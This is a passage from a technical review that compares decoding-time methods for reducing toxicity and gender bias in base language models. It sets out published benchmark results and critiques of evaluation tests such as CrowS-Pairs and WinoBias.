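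The amount of training data needed depends on the attribute. DExperts worked with about 650 toxic comments, but FUDGE, trained on 792 examples of gender stereotyping, had almost no effect on pronouns. Insults have obvious markers, whereas a stereotype can be just an ordinary pronoun after a job title.

Someone with labelled data can also combine the two approaches. Dekoninck and colleagues' formulas can include a classifier's score as an extra term in a prompt contrast. The classifier then has to run at every token, because their speculative sampling can postpone evaluating a second prompt but not running a classifier.

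## Toxicity results: prompt contrasts against plain prompting and trained models

Five experiments, published between 2021 and 2026, cover most of the methods described so far. In all five, researchers scored text from base models with Perspective, but they chose very different settings:

| Main method tested | Main models | Prompts | Generated text | Toxicity statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debiasing | GPT2-XL | 1,225 challenging prompts | 20 tokens, beam search | Share of continuations scoring at least 0.5 |
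| PREADD | OPT-6.7B | 1,000 random prompts and the 1,000 most toxic | 32 tokens, pure sampling | Mean score |
| Union operator | Llama-2-13b, Pythia-12b, MPT-7b | 2,000 toxic forum messages | Replies of about 32 tokens | Mean score |
| RSA-Control | GPT-2 Large | 1,199 challenging prompts | 20 tokens, beam search | Share of continuations above 0.5 |
| TIDE | GPT-2 Large | 1,199 challenging prompts | Three continuations of 20 tokens, temperature 0.1 | Share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5 |

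Because of these differences and the changes to Perspective, only figures from the same experiment are comparable.

### Self-Debiasing against no control

Schick and colleagues ran Self-Debiasing on GPT2-XL with six harmful lines at once, one for each attribute they scored with Perspective. They also tried two existing methods. One was a list of 403 banned words. The other was DAPT, in this case further training on 10,000 documents with low Perspective scores. These are the percentages of continuations that Perspective flagged for four of the six attributes:

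| Method | Toxicity | Profanity | Threat | Identity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 61.1% | 53.5% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 39.1% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7% | 29.2% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 24.6% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| Banned words | 44.5% | 34.8% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| Banned words and Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5% | 29.0% | 11.7% | 11.3% |
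| DAPT | 51.5% | 44.4% | 12.7% | 14.3% |
| DAPT and Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 | 40.8% | 34.9% | 10.1% | 9.9% |

At λ = 100, about 361 of the 1,225 continuations were toxic, compared with about 749 without control. All six attributes fell by more than half. Successive increases in λ reduced toxicity by 15.4, 11.0 and 5.2 points. The minimum multiplier of .01 may partly explain why the reductions shrank. At λ = 50, any word whose probability rises by more than about .09 after a harmful line already gets this minimum, so doubling λ affects only words with smaller rises.

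The list of banned words reduced toxicity about as much as Self-Debiasing at λ = 10, and it needs no extra passes through the model. But it hardly affected threats, probably because threats can consist entirely of ordinary words. Self-Debiasing reduced threats by 30% even at its weakest setting. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, so they seem to catch partly different text.

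The wording of the harmful lines also affected toxicity. Schick and colleagues replaced the descriptions with single keywords in brackets, such as "rude" and "violent". With these keywords, 36.9% of GPT2-XL's continuations were toxic at λ = 100, a higher share than with the full descriptions at λ = 50.

Schick and colleagues saw limited value in comparisons with methods that need extra resources, such as labelled data. They tested neither a trained second model nor plain prompting.

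### PREADD against plain prompting

Pei and colleagues did test plain prompting. Their instruction denied, one by one, the harms that PREADD's fixed sentence describes. The two methods therefore used almost the same words, one as a request and the other as something to steer away from. These are the mean toxicity scores on OPT-6.7B and, in a smaller repeat of the experiment, on GPT-J-6B:

| Method | OPT-6.7B, random prompts | OPT-6.7B, most toxic prompts | GPT-J-6B, most toxic prompts |
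|---|---|---|---|
| No control | .152 | .375 | .301 |
| Plain prompting | .200 | .441 | .332 |
| FUDGE | .128 | .355 | .293 |
| PREADD, fixed sentence | .134 | .299 | .269 |
| PREADD, retrieved sentence | .122 | .326 | .240 |

Plain prompting made the text more toxic in all three tests. The polite prompt had the same effect on GPT-2 in Wang and Demberg's experiment, which used beam search. Pei and colleagues used pure sampling and larger models, so the problem isn't limited to beam search or GPT-2. However, their instruction contains several negations, so the models' poor handling of "not" could be part of the cause here.

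Both versions of PREADD reduced toxicity in every test. On the most toxic prompts, the fixed sentence lowered OPT-6.7B's mean toxicity score from .375 to .299 and did better than the retrieved sentence. The retrieved sentence did better on random prompts and on GPT-J.

The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the score includes the prompt. PREADD's fixed sentence lowered average toxicity on the most toxic set by .076 when Pei and colleagues scored continuations alone, but by .015, from .757 to .742, when they scored prompts and continuations together.

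The gap was wider in Wang and Demberg's experiment, the only other one of the five with a plain-prompting baseline. With the polite prompt, 58.4% of GPT-2 Large's continuations were toxic, compared with 27.8% for Self-Debiasing and 22.0% for RSA-Control at its stronger setting. So prompt contrasts clearly beat plain prompting on base models. None of the five experiments tests this on instruction-tuned models, where plain prompting is a much stronger baseline.

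### Prompt contrasts against FUDGE

FUDGE was the only trained auxiliary model that Pei and colleagues tested. On the most toxic prompts, both versions of PREADD had significantly lower toxicity scores than FUDGE on OPT-6.7B, and they also scored lower on GPT-J. On random prompts, FUDGE's score of .128 fell between the two PREADD scores, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = .38 and .46).

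On the most toxic prompts, FUDGE lowered the mean toxicity score by only .020 with OPT-6.7B and .008 with GPT-J, even though its classifier was trained on labels from the same dataset as the test prompts. The standard FUDGE formula has no strength setting that Pei and colleagues could have raised. PREADD did outperform FUDGE, but FUDGE was a weak baseline here.

Dekoninck and colleagues compared the same two methods on a different task. They took 2,000 toxic messages from the "politically incorrect" board of the web forum 4chan and used three base models to write the next speaker's reply. This leaves more room for harmless text than finishing someone else's insult does. They trained FUDGE's classifier on comments from a Jigsaw competition. The mean toxicity scores were:

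| Method | Llama-2-13b | Pythia-12b | MPT-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | .288 | .264 | .269 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 | .251 | .230 | .253 |
| FUDGE | .234 | .212 | .241 |
| PREADD, λ = 0.6 | .208 | .183 | .190 |
| Union, λ = 0.96 | .201 | .170 | .193 |
| Union, λ = 0.99 | .186 | .171 | .188 |
| Union, λ = 0.96, with classifier | .172 | .148 | .174 |
| Union, λ = 0.99, with classifier | .162 | .150 | .174 |

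PREADD beat FUDGE on all three models, and FUDGE beat Self-Debiasing. Self-Debiasing ran only at λ = 10, the weakest setting Schick and colleagues had tried. At λ = 0.96, the union operator roughly matched PREADD on toxicity and had a clearer advantage in perplexity. On Pythia-12b, for example, its perplexity was 22.9, almost the same as with no control, while PREADD's was 32.4.

The lowest scores came from combining the union operator with FUDGE's classifier. Dekoninck and colleagues gave the classifier a weight of .04 in the formula with λ = 0.96, and .01 in the one with λ = 0.99. Because the method divides the whole formula by 1 − λ, which is also .04 or .01, the classifier's effective weight is 1, the same as in FUDGE. The most successful method was therefore a prompt contrast with FUDGE added at full strength, and it needs labelled data just as FUDGE does.

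The two controls partly overlap. On Llama-2-13b, FUDGE alone lowered the score by .054. Adding its classifier to the union operator at λ = 0.96 lowered the score by a further .029.

Dekoninck and colleagues also ran the experiment on the four sizes of GPT-2, with weaker settings for PREADD and the union operator:

| Method | Small | Medium | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | .30 | .31 | .29 | .31 |
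| Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 | .31 | .31 | .30 | .33 |
| FUDGE | .27 | .27 | .25 | .28 |
| PREADD, λ = 0.5 | .28 | .29 | .24 | .27 |
| Union, λ = 0.9 | .28 | .27 | .21 | .26 |
| Union, λ = 0.9, with classifier | .24 | .23 | .20 | .23 |

FUDGE beat PREADD on the two smaller models, and PREADD was slightly ahead on the two larger ones. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that small models don't interpret the harmful prompt well enough. The size of PREADD's effect fits this explanation, since it lowered the score by .02 on the two smallest models, by .04 to .05 on the next two, and by about .08 on Llama, Pythia and MPT. But the control was also stronger on those last three models, which could account for some of the larger effect.

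Self-Debiasing didn't reduce toxicity at any size of GPT-2. This is surprising, because Schick and colleagues had used the same debiasing strength on GPT2-XL and reduced the share of toxic text by a quarter. They used different prompts and a different statistic, but neither obviously explains why the effect would disappear.

### GeDi and DExperts against prompt contrasts

Wang and Demberg compared prompt contrasts with two stronger trained methods, GeDi and DExperts. They also included Toxification Reversal, a 2023 method by Leong and colleagues that contrasts a harmful prompt with a harmless one inside the model. It measures how the prompts change the output of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, and then pushes each head in the harmless direction. These are the results on GPT-2 Large, with perplexity measured by GPT-J:

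| Method | Needs training | Toxicity | Profanity | Threat | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | No | 51.9% | 41.4% | 5.8% | 27.5 |
| Toxification Reversal | No | 36.8% | 30.2% | 3.7% | 29.1 |
| Self-Debiasing | No | 27.8% | 21.0% | 1.8% | 39.3 |
| RSA-Control, α from 10 to 20 | No | 25.7% | 19.8% | 1.9% | 38.6 |
| RSA-Control, α from 15 to 25 | No | 22.0% | 17.1% | 1.5% | 42.5 |
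| DAPT | Yes | 35.0% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 24.4 |
| DExperts | Yes | 9.8% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 40.5 |
| GeDi | Yes | 8.2% | 6.5% | 0.7% | 50.5 |

GeDi and DExperts reduced toxicity far more than the other methods. DExperts produced less than half as much toxic text as the stronger version of RSA-Control, and its perplexity was slightly lower, so its text was no less fluent. GeDi had the lowest toxicity but also the highest perplexity.

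Most of DExperts' lead over the stronger RSA-Control came from profanity. Both produced the same share of threats, 1.5%, but RSA-Control produced about three times as much profanity. DExperts' training data could explain this, since comments that people have labelled as toxic contain many swear words. A general description of harmful text in a prompt may not single out those words as clearly.

Among the methods that need no training, RSA-Control was a little better than Self-Debiasing. At its weaker setting, it produced about 25 fewer toxic continuations out of 1,199, with slightly lower perplexity. Wang and Demberg also tried holding α constant. Letting it vary from word to word gave a better balance of toxicity and perplexity, except on GPT2-XL.

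In 2026, Saglam and Kalogerias reran several older methods on the same model to compare them with TIDE. TIDE adjusts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, rather than the prompt's wording or the next-word probabilities. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE makes eight copies of the embeddings with random noise added, generates a continuation from each, and scores the continuations with Perspective. From these scores it estimates which change to the embeddings would lower the toxicity, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats the process until a continuation scores below 0.5. This took 3.2 rounds per prompt on average, or nearly 30 trial continuations.

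Two of the other methods in the comparison are also new here. DeStein shifts the model's internal activations in a direction learned from pairs of toxic and harmless texts. SASA learns a boundary between toxic and harmless text in the model's internal representations, and raises the probability of words on the harmless side. RAD and SASA each have a control strength, β. Saglam and Kalogerias used default settings for the other older methods:

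| Method | Mean score | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | .495 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| SASA, β = 100 | .481 | 62.1% | 4.2 |
| DExperts | .460 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| Toxification Reversal | .271 | 32.1% | 6.6 |
| GeDi | .245 | 25.0% | 7.5 |
| RAD, β = 50 | .157 | 12.0% | 5.5 |
| RAD, β = 100 | .102 | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| DeStein | .087 | 6.2% | 8.7 |
| TIDE | .122 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

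DExperts barely improved on the uncontrolled model, although it had been nearly as good as GeDi in Wang and Demberg's experiment. It also did worse than Toxification Reversal, which had left almost four times as much toxic text as DExperts in that earlier experiment. Both experiments used GPT-2 Large and the challenging prompts, so the reversal must come from how the researchers ran the methods or measured the results.

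SASA's failure depended on the temperature. At temperature 1.0, in a further test with 25 continuations per prompt, it lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from .912 to .448. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at temperature 0.1 the model's next-word distribution is so concentrated that SASA's adjustments hardly change the outcome.

TIDE produced toxic continuations for the fewest prompts, but it used Perspective's scores as guidance. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the text with Detoxify, TIDE's expected maximum toxicity on GPT-2 Large was only slightly lower than RAD's at similar perplexity (.114 against .121). TIDE is also slower, averaging 4.4 seconds per prompt on this model against 0.6 for RAD.

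The rerun is only indirect evidence about prompt contrasts. Saglam and Kalogerias didn't include Self-Debiasing, PREADD or RSA-Control, and Toxification Reversal applies its contrast inside the model rather than to the next-word distribution.

### What human raters found

In three of the experiments, people also judged whether the text was toxic:

| Model and method | Continuations per method | Toxic without control | Toxic with control |
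|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, Self-Debiasing at λ = 100 | 100 | 39.0% | 19.7% |
| OPT-6.7B, PREADD with fixed sentence | 400 | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-2 Large, Toxification Reversal | 50 | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-2 Large, Self-Debiasing | 50 | 67% | 39% |
| GPT-2 Large, RSA-Control | 50 | 67% | 28% |

The raters also found that each method reduces toxicity. For Self-Debiasing on GPT2-XL, their ratings showed a relative drop of 49%, close to the 55% drop in Perspective's scores for the same continuations. They rated the controlled text slightly more fluent and coherent.

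Pei and colleagues told their raters to judge each continuation regardless of how toxic the prompt was, and to go with their first instinct. PREADD reduced the number of toxic continuations from about 224 to 175 out of 400, a statistically significant drop. The share of fluent continuations fell from 61.5% to 56.5% and the share that stayed on topic rose from 55.5% to 60.0%, but neither change was significant.

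PREADD looked worse in an earlier, smaller evaluation, in which Pei and colleagues asked raters to compare continuations in pairs for 100 prompts from the most toxic set. Raters preferred PREADD on toxicity by 43% to 30%, but preferred the uncontrolled model on fluency by 41% to 32% and on relevance by 42% to 31%. The researchers dropped this format because a continuation could lose for being slightly less fluent even when it was fluent enough. That objection is reasonable, but people comparing texts directly may notice small losses of quality that yes-or-no ratings are too coarse to detect.

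Wang and Demberg's sample was much smaller. Three people judged each continuation, but RSA-Control and Self-Debiasing differed by only five or six continuations out of 50. The larger gap between RSA-Control and the uncontrolled model is more reliable. The raters also found RSA-Control less coherent on average than the uncontrolled model, scoring it 4.40 out of 5 against 4.73. Wang and Demberg argue that avoiding toxicity requires moving away from the topic and style of such toxic prompts.

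Dekoninck and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge instead. It received a forum message and two replies in random order, with instructions to prefer the reply that was both harmless and relevant, or to choose neither. They compared PREADD with the union operator at λ = 0.96:

| Model | Union preferred / PREADD preferred | Union with classifier preferred / PREADD preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 40% / 38% | 43% / 35% |
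| Pythia-12b | 41% / 33% | 41% / 32% |
| MPT-7b | 41% / 32% | 42% / 34% |

The classifier lowered the Perspective scores of all three models but clearly changed GPT-4's preferences only on Llama-2-13b. GPT-4 also judged relevance, so one possible explanation is that the classifier made the replies less relevant as well as less toxic. Alternatively, the classifier, which was trained on Jigsaw's data, may have mainly removed text that Perspective in particular scores as toxic.

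None of the three human evaluations included FUDGE, GeDi or DExperts. Only Perspective scores therefore support the large lead of GeDi and DExperts over prompt contrasts in Wang and Demberg's experiment, and Perspective shares its origins with the comments used to train both methods.

### Newer models and milder prompts

Saglam and Kalogerias also tested three newer open models, with RAD and SASA as the only rivals to TIDE. These are the percentages of challenging prompts with at least one toxic continuation, again at temperature 0.1:

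| Model | No control | SASA, β = 100 | RAD, β = 50 | RAD, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% | 62.9% | 14.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 28.9% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 58.8% | 56.1% | 12.1% | 6.9% |

Without control, Llama 3.1-8B produced toxic text for 61.7% of prompts, barely better than GPT-2 Large's 63.9%, although it is five years newer and has about ten times as many parameters. Better text prediction alone doesn't make a base model less toxic. Qwen3-4B produced toxic text for only half as many prompts, so the choice of model can matter as much as some of the controls.

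RAD worked nearly as well on these models as on GPT-2 Large, unlike in Deng and Raffel's earlier test on LLaMA 7B. Saglam and Kalogerias used a later, optimised version of RAD, and their result suggests that a trained auxiliary model can work with other model families. RAD also made the text less fluent, raising the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B from 3.5 to 6.1 at β = 100. TIDE left 6.0% of prompts with a toxic continuation on the same model, at a perplexity of 5.2, and 0.3% on Qwen3-4B.

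*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, contrasting the predictions of a model's layers instead of its predictions under two prompts. This raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's average rate of safe answers to adversarial questions from 42% to 58%.

All these models were far less toxic on milder prompts. Saglam and Kalogerias also used AttaQ, a set of 1,402 questions meant to provoke harmful answers, and BOLD, a set of 23,679 text openings for measuring bias. The percentages of prompts with a toxic continuation were:

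| Model and method | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, no control | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, RAD at β = 100 | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, no control | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-2 Large, DExperts | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-2 Large, GeDi | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-2 Large, Toxification Reversal | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 Large, DeStein | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Toxification Reversal beat GeDi on both sets, although GeDi had done better on the challenging prompts. On BOLD, toxicity can fall by at most 1.4 percentage points, and by at most 0.3 for Llama 3.1-8B. At such low rates, Perspective's false positives could account for much of the remaining measured toxicity.

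## Gender bias: what the tests measure and what the controls change

A model shows gender bias when it writes "her" for nearly every nurse and "his" for nearly every carpenter. A single sentence such as "The nurse finished her shift" can't reveal this pattern, so tests compare probabilities across many sentences. Most of the evidence on prompt contrasts comes from two tests, one based on pronouns after job titles and the other on pairs of sentences. Neither needs an outside scorer such as Perspective, so anyone who can run the model can repeat them.

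### The pronoun test

Pei and colleagues built their test from the WinoBias sentences in which the pronoun can refer to only one person. In each, one person does something to another "and then" does something else to that same person, now referred to by a pronoun, as in the invented example "The lawyer called the nurse and then thanked her for the advice." The researchers cut each sentence off just before the pronoun and compared the model's probabilities for three female and three male pronouns. The test set has 792 sentences, or about 20 for each of the 40 occupations.

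Each occupation gets a female-pronoun probability *f*, the female share of the probability that the model gives to these six pronouns. The *pronoun bias score* is the distance of *f* from .5, averaged over the occupations:

$$\text{pronoun bias score} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40}\left|f_i - 0.5\right|$$

The score ranges from 0 (best) to .5 (worst). On uncontrolled OPT-6.7B, nurses (*f* = .805) contribute .305 to the average and carpenters (*f* = .105) contribute .395. The word "them" does not affect the score, even if it is the most likely next word.

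This score mixes two kinds of bias, linking gender to particular jobs and favoring one gender overall. A model that gives female pronouns a probability of .70 for nurses and .30 for carpenters scores .20. A model that gives them .30 for both jobs also scores .20, even though it favors male pronouns regardless of the job.

The *stereotype gap* is the difference in average female-pronoun probability between WinoBias's 20 stereotypically female occupations and its 20 stereotypically male ones. It differs between the two models in the example, at .40 for the first and 0 for the second. The gap isn't sufficient by itself either, since a model that called everybody "he" would also have a gap of 0.

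### The sentence-pair test

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences, and 262 of the pairs are about gender. One sentence in each pair is more stereotyped than the other. In one pair, the person who spends all day cooking for Thanksgiving is "my mom" in one sentence and "my dad" in the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability.

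The target score is 50%. At 40%, the model favours the less stereotyped sentence more often than not, which counts as bias in the opposite direction, so a control can be too strong. In one experiment by Wang and Demberg, RSA-Control lowered GPT2-large's nationality score from 47.8%, already close to the target, to 37.7%.

The score also doesn't measure how large each preference is. A model that assigns the stereotyped sentence a 1% higher probability than its counterpart gets the same mark for that pair as one that assigns it a probability 100 times higher. A control could halve every preference without changing the score, or change the score a lot by reversing preferences that were already slight.

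A model that chose between the sentences at random would score 50% on average. With 262 pairs, its score would fall between about 44% and 56% in 95% of tests. So a score of 53% isn't good evidence that a model is biased, and a score of 50% doesn't show that it is fair.

### Criticism of both tests

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks, including WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs, and found that such benchmarks often fail to state clearly what they measure and rest on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. According to a later survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), nearly half of the items in the four benchmarks are ambiguous about which stereotype they capture. CrowS-Pairs now carries a warning about the reliability of its data. The paper that introduced CrowS-Pairs had called it substantially more reliable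 than the StereoSet benchmark, because crowdworkers validated 80% of a sample of its items and 62% of StereoSet's.

The survey also notes that WinoBias relies on US Department of Labor figures, although researchers use it to test English-language models everywhere. Its "stereotypically female" occupations include accountant, editor and tailor. OPT-6.7B associates all three mainly with men, giving female pronouns probabilities of .23, .17 and .20. The model favors male pronouns for 11 of the 20 occupations in the female group.

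*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that CrowS-Pairs uses short, isolated sentences, which can't reveal a bias that depends on context or builds up over a longer text. The pronoun test has the same limitation.

These problems matter more for judging how biased a model is overall than for judging whether a control changes its behaviour on a fixed set of sentences. They also matter more for CrowS-Pairs than for the pronoun test. If half the sentence pairs in CrowS-Pairs don't clearly test a stereotype, a shift towards 50% could come largely from those pairs. The pronoun test is easier to interpret because it measures how likely a model is to write "she" or "he" after a job title.

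### PREADD, plain prompting and FUDGE

For gender, PREADD steers away from the line "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes", and plain prompting uses the same line with "does not exhibit". Pei and colleagues report these pronoun bias scores:

| Method | OPT-6.7B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | .201 | .252 |
| Plain prompting | .254 | .219 |
| FUDGE | .201 | .255 |
| PREADD | .157 | .146 |

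PREADD has the lowest bias score on both models. On OPT-6.7B, its improvement over no control is statistically significant (p = .004 in a paired test across the 40 occupations), as are its leads over the other two methods. Plain prompting made OPT-6.7B more biased but GPT-J less biased, so a simple request can increase or reduce bias even among base models of similar size.

FUDGE had almost no effect. On OPT-6.7B, it changed the probability of a female pronoun by no more than .004 for any occupation. Pei and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's small training set of 792 examples.

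However, more data might not have helped. The training examples were all either stereotyped or anti-stereotyped, so a perfect classifier would give "her" after "nurse" a probability of 1 of being stereotyped, and "him" a probability of 0. FUDGE would multiply the stereotyped pronoun's probability by zero, leaving "him" with all the probability for nurses and "her" with all of it for carpenters. The pronoun bias score would be .5, the worst possible. FUDGE could have reached a good score only if the classifier's probabilities were the right distance from 0 and 1, so it is a weak baseline here too.

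### What changed in each occupation

Pei and colleagues also published the female-pronoun probability on OPT-6.7B for every occupation. The remaining figures in this part are new calculations from those probabilities.

PREADD moved the probability of a female pronoun closer to .5 for 25 of the 40 occupations and further away for 14, and left it unchanged for one. It made female pronouns more likely for 33 of the 40, and their average probability rose from .370 to .442. Because OPT-6.7B favours male pronouns overall, a general shift towards "she" improves the score even if it has nothing to do with stereotypes.

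The same shift increases bias where the model already leans female. Of the ten occupations that started above .5, eight moved further from it. Some changes were tiny, such as the rise from .805 to .808 for nurses, but counsellors went from .527 to .609 and supervisors from .559 to .682. Cashiers moved from .518 to .500, and receptionists stayed at .819.

Could a general shift explain the whole improvement? One way to check is to apply a control that knows nothing about occupations. Adding a constant 0.6 to the log-odds of a female pronoun multiplies the odds of "she" against "he" by 1.82 in every occupation alike. Here is how that compares with the real methods:

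| Measure | No control | Plain prompting | PREADD | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun bias score | .201 | .254 | .157 | .155 |
| – stereotypically male jobs only | .224 | .316 | .135 | .131 |
| – stereotypically female jobs only | .178 | .192 | .179 | .179 |
| Average female-pronoun probability | .370 | .301 | .442 | .496 |
| – stereotypically male jobs only | .282 | .184 | .403 | .408 |
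| – stereotypically female jobs only | .459 | .419 | .481 | .584 |
| Stereotype gap | .178 | .235 | .078 | .176 |

The constant shift has a pronoun bias score of .155, as good as PREADD's .157. Splitting the score by type of job doesn't distinguish the two methods, since both improve the male group's score by about the same amount and leave the female group's unchanged. The constant shift isn't a serious rival to PREADD, because choosing the constant requires knowing in advance that the model favors male pronouns. But it shows that a model can match PREADD's overall score while associating jobs with genders almost as strongly as before.

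The stereotype gap, unlike the headline score, shows that PREADD weakens the link between job and pronoun. The constant shift leaves the gap at .176, while PREADD cuts it by more than half, from .178 to .078. PREADD raises the average female-pronoun probability by .121 in stereotypically male jobs but by only .022 in stereotypically female ones. The difference between these two increases is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to come from chance variation among the occupations.

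Part of the reduction in the gap comes from overshooting. Salespeople went from .476 to .681, which replaces a slight lean towards "he" with a marked lean towards "she". Supervisors, another stereotypically male job in WinoBias, also moved further above .5. Without these two occupations, the gap still falls by almost half, from .204 to .109.

The improvement is mostly in manual and outdoor jobs. The probability rose from .276 to .514 for mechanics, from .226 to .460 for construction workers and from .205 to .435 for farmers. It barely changed for chief executives (.151 to .181) or labourers (.145 to .173). The strongest female stereotypes also remain, with nurses, receptionists and housekeepers all above .8.

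Stronger control brings little further benefit. Pei and colleagues found that the pronoun bias score falls to .149 at α = −1.5, then rises to .164 at α = −4 and stays there at −5. They think stronger control corrupts the model's output distribution. Overshooting an even pronoun split could produce the same pattern without any corruption. In PREADD's formula, doubling α doubles the change in log-odds, which would take construction workers from .460 to about .71 and farmers from .435 to about .70.

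### Asserting and denying a stereotype have the same effect

PREADD's results can also explain why plain prompting backfired on OPT-6.7B. At α = −1, the method reverses the change that the harmful line causes in each pronoun's log-odds. Running the formula backwards therefore gives an estimate of what the harmful line does by itself:

$$\text{log-odds with harmful line} = 2 \times \text{log-odds with no control} - \text{log-odds with PREADD}$$

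For mechanics, this is 2 × (−0.96) − 0.06 = −1.98, a female-pronoun probability of .12. These estimates are approximate, because they use averages over sentences. They are also new calculations, but the other columns below come from Pei and colleagues' results:

| Occupation | No control | "Exhibits gender stereotypes" (estimate) | "Does not exhibit gender stereotypes" | PREADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
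| Mechanic | .28 | .12 | .11 | .51 |
| Farmer | .21 | .08 | .08 | .44 |
| Janitor | .19 | .09 | .09 | .37 |
| Salesperson | .48 | .28 | .23 | .68 |
| Nurse | .81 | .80 | .77 | .81 |
| Receptionist | .82 | .82 | .76 | .82 |

The two instructions have opposite meanings, but the probabilities after them differ by an average of only .02 over all 40 occupations. OPT-6.7B's output seems to depend on the mention of gender stereotypes and very little on the "not". Both instructions worsen the bias by making "he" much more likely in many stereotypically male jobs, and PREADD reduces it by shifting the probabilities by the same amount in the opposite direction. On this model, steering away from the polite instruction should work about as well as steering away from the harmful one.

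This also explains PREADD's lopsided results. The harmful line hardly changes the pronouns for nurses and receptionists, so PREADD has almost nothing to reverse there. A line that mentioned women's jobs might do better, but Pei and colleagues tested only one wording.

GPT-J probably responds differently. Both plain prompting and PREADD lowered its pronoun bias score, which would be unlikely if asserting and denying stereotypes had the same effect. Pei and colleagues published no GPT-J figures for individual occupations, so nobody can repeat the calculation or check how much of the model's larger improvement, from .252 to .146, reflects a smaller stereotype gap.

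### Self-Debiasing and RSA-Control on sentence pairs

Schick and colleagues tested Self-Debiasing on CrowS-Pairs with BERT and RoBERTa, masked language models that predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. To score a sentence, the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model gave the correct words. The harmful line said that the text discriminates against people because of their gender.

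Wang and Demberg later ran Self-Debiasing and RSA-Control on four sizes of GPT-2. RSA-Control compared the same harmful line with one saying that the text does *not* discriminate. These are the percentages of gender pairs in which each model gave the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability:

| Model | No control | Self-Debiasing | RSA-Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.0 | 51.9 | – |
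| BERT-large | 55.3 | 54.2 | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.4 | 54.2 | – |
| GPT2-small | 56.9 | 56.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-medium | 59.2 | 50.4* | 50.8 |
| GPT2-large | 59.2 | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 59.9 | 53.1* | 50.0* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from no control (p < .05). Schick and colleagues reported no significance tests for the first three models.

Every score moved towards 50% without passing it. That consistency is some evidence of an effect, but most of the individual changes are small. Each of the 262 pairs accounts for 0.38 percentage points, so the improvement on BERT-large amounts to three pairs, and Self-Debiasing's improvement on GPT2-small amounts to two. Only three of the eight changes on GPT-2 are significant. RSA-Control scored closer to 50% than Self-Debiasing on three of the four sizes, but the two methods never differed significantly on gender.

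On GPT2-medium, Self-Debiasing lowered the number of stereotyped choices by 23 and RSA-Control by 22, yet only the first change is significant. Wang and Demberg used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs where the model's choice changed. Under this test, a net change of 22 is insignificant only if many choices changed in both directions, and such changes largely cancel out in the overall score. If the published result is right, RSA-Control must have changed the model's choice in more than 110 of the 262 pairs, and in over 40 of those the model switched to the more stereotyped sentence.

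Schick and colleagues give one reason the method may work poorly on this test. Both sentences in a pair can be prejudiced, for instance when each makes the same sweeping insult about a different group. A line about discrimination in the prompt then makes both sentences more likely, so steering away from discrimination doesn't favour either one.

The gender line is also about discrimination, which many of the pairs don't involve. A sentence about a mother cooking for Thanksgiving discriminates against nobody, and is stereotyped only in that similar sentences about fathers are rarer. The line may do little to pick out this kind of bias, which could be one reason why the effects are modest.

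### A fairer trained rival

A better test of auxiliary models would use a method, such as DExperts, that can learn from little data and has a strength setting. *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Tong, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) adapts DExperts to social bias. The expert is a small model trained on anti-stereotyped sentences, and the anti-expert is a small model trained on stereotyped ones. After "The woman worked as a", the difference between their predictions should make "doctor" more likely and "nurse" less likely.

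For gender, each small model had only 505 sentences, a tenth of them for validation. The total is not far from the 792 examples that FUDGE's classifier had. Training took about five minutes on one GPU. GPT-2 Small steered GPT-2 Medium, and Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3.2 3B.

Tong and colleagues report that their method reduced bias on several measures for gender, race and religion, but made the models' predictions somewhat worse. Retraining the main model on the anti-stereotyped sentences did slightly better. Their method reduced bias about as much as Trigger, an earlier technique that searches for a string of tokens to add to the prompt, and worsened the model's predictions less. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

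These results suggest that a shortage of data wasn't the only reason FUDGE failed. A classifier gets one label per sentence, whereas a language model learns from every word in it. Users can also adjust how strongly the small experts steer the output, so they can stop near an even balance instead of reversing the stereotype. But Tong and colleagues tested neither a prompt contrast nor pronouns after job titles, so there is still no direct comparison between PREADD and a competent auxiliary model on gender bias.

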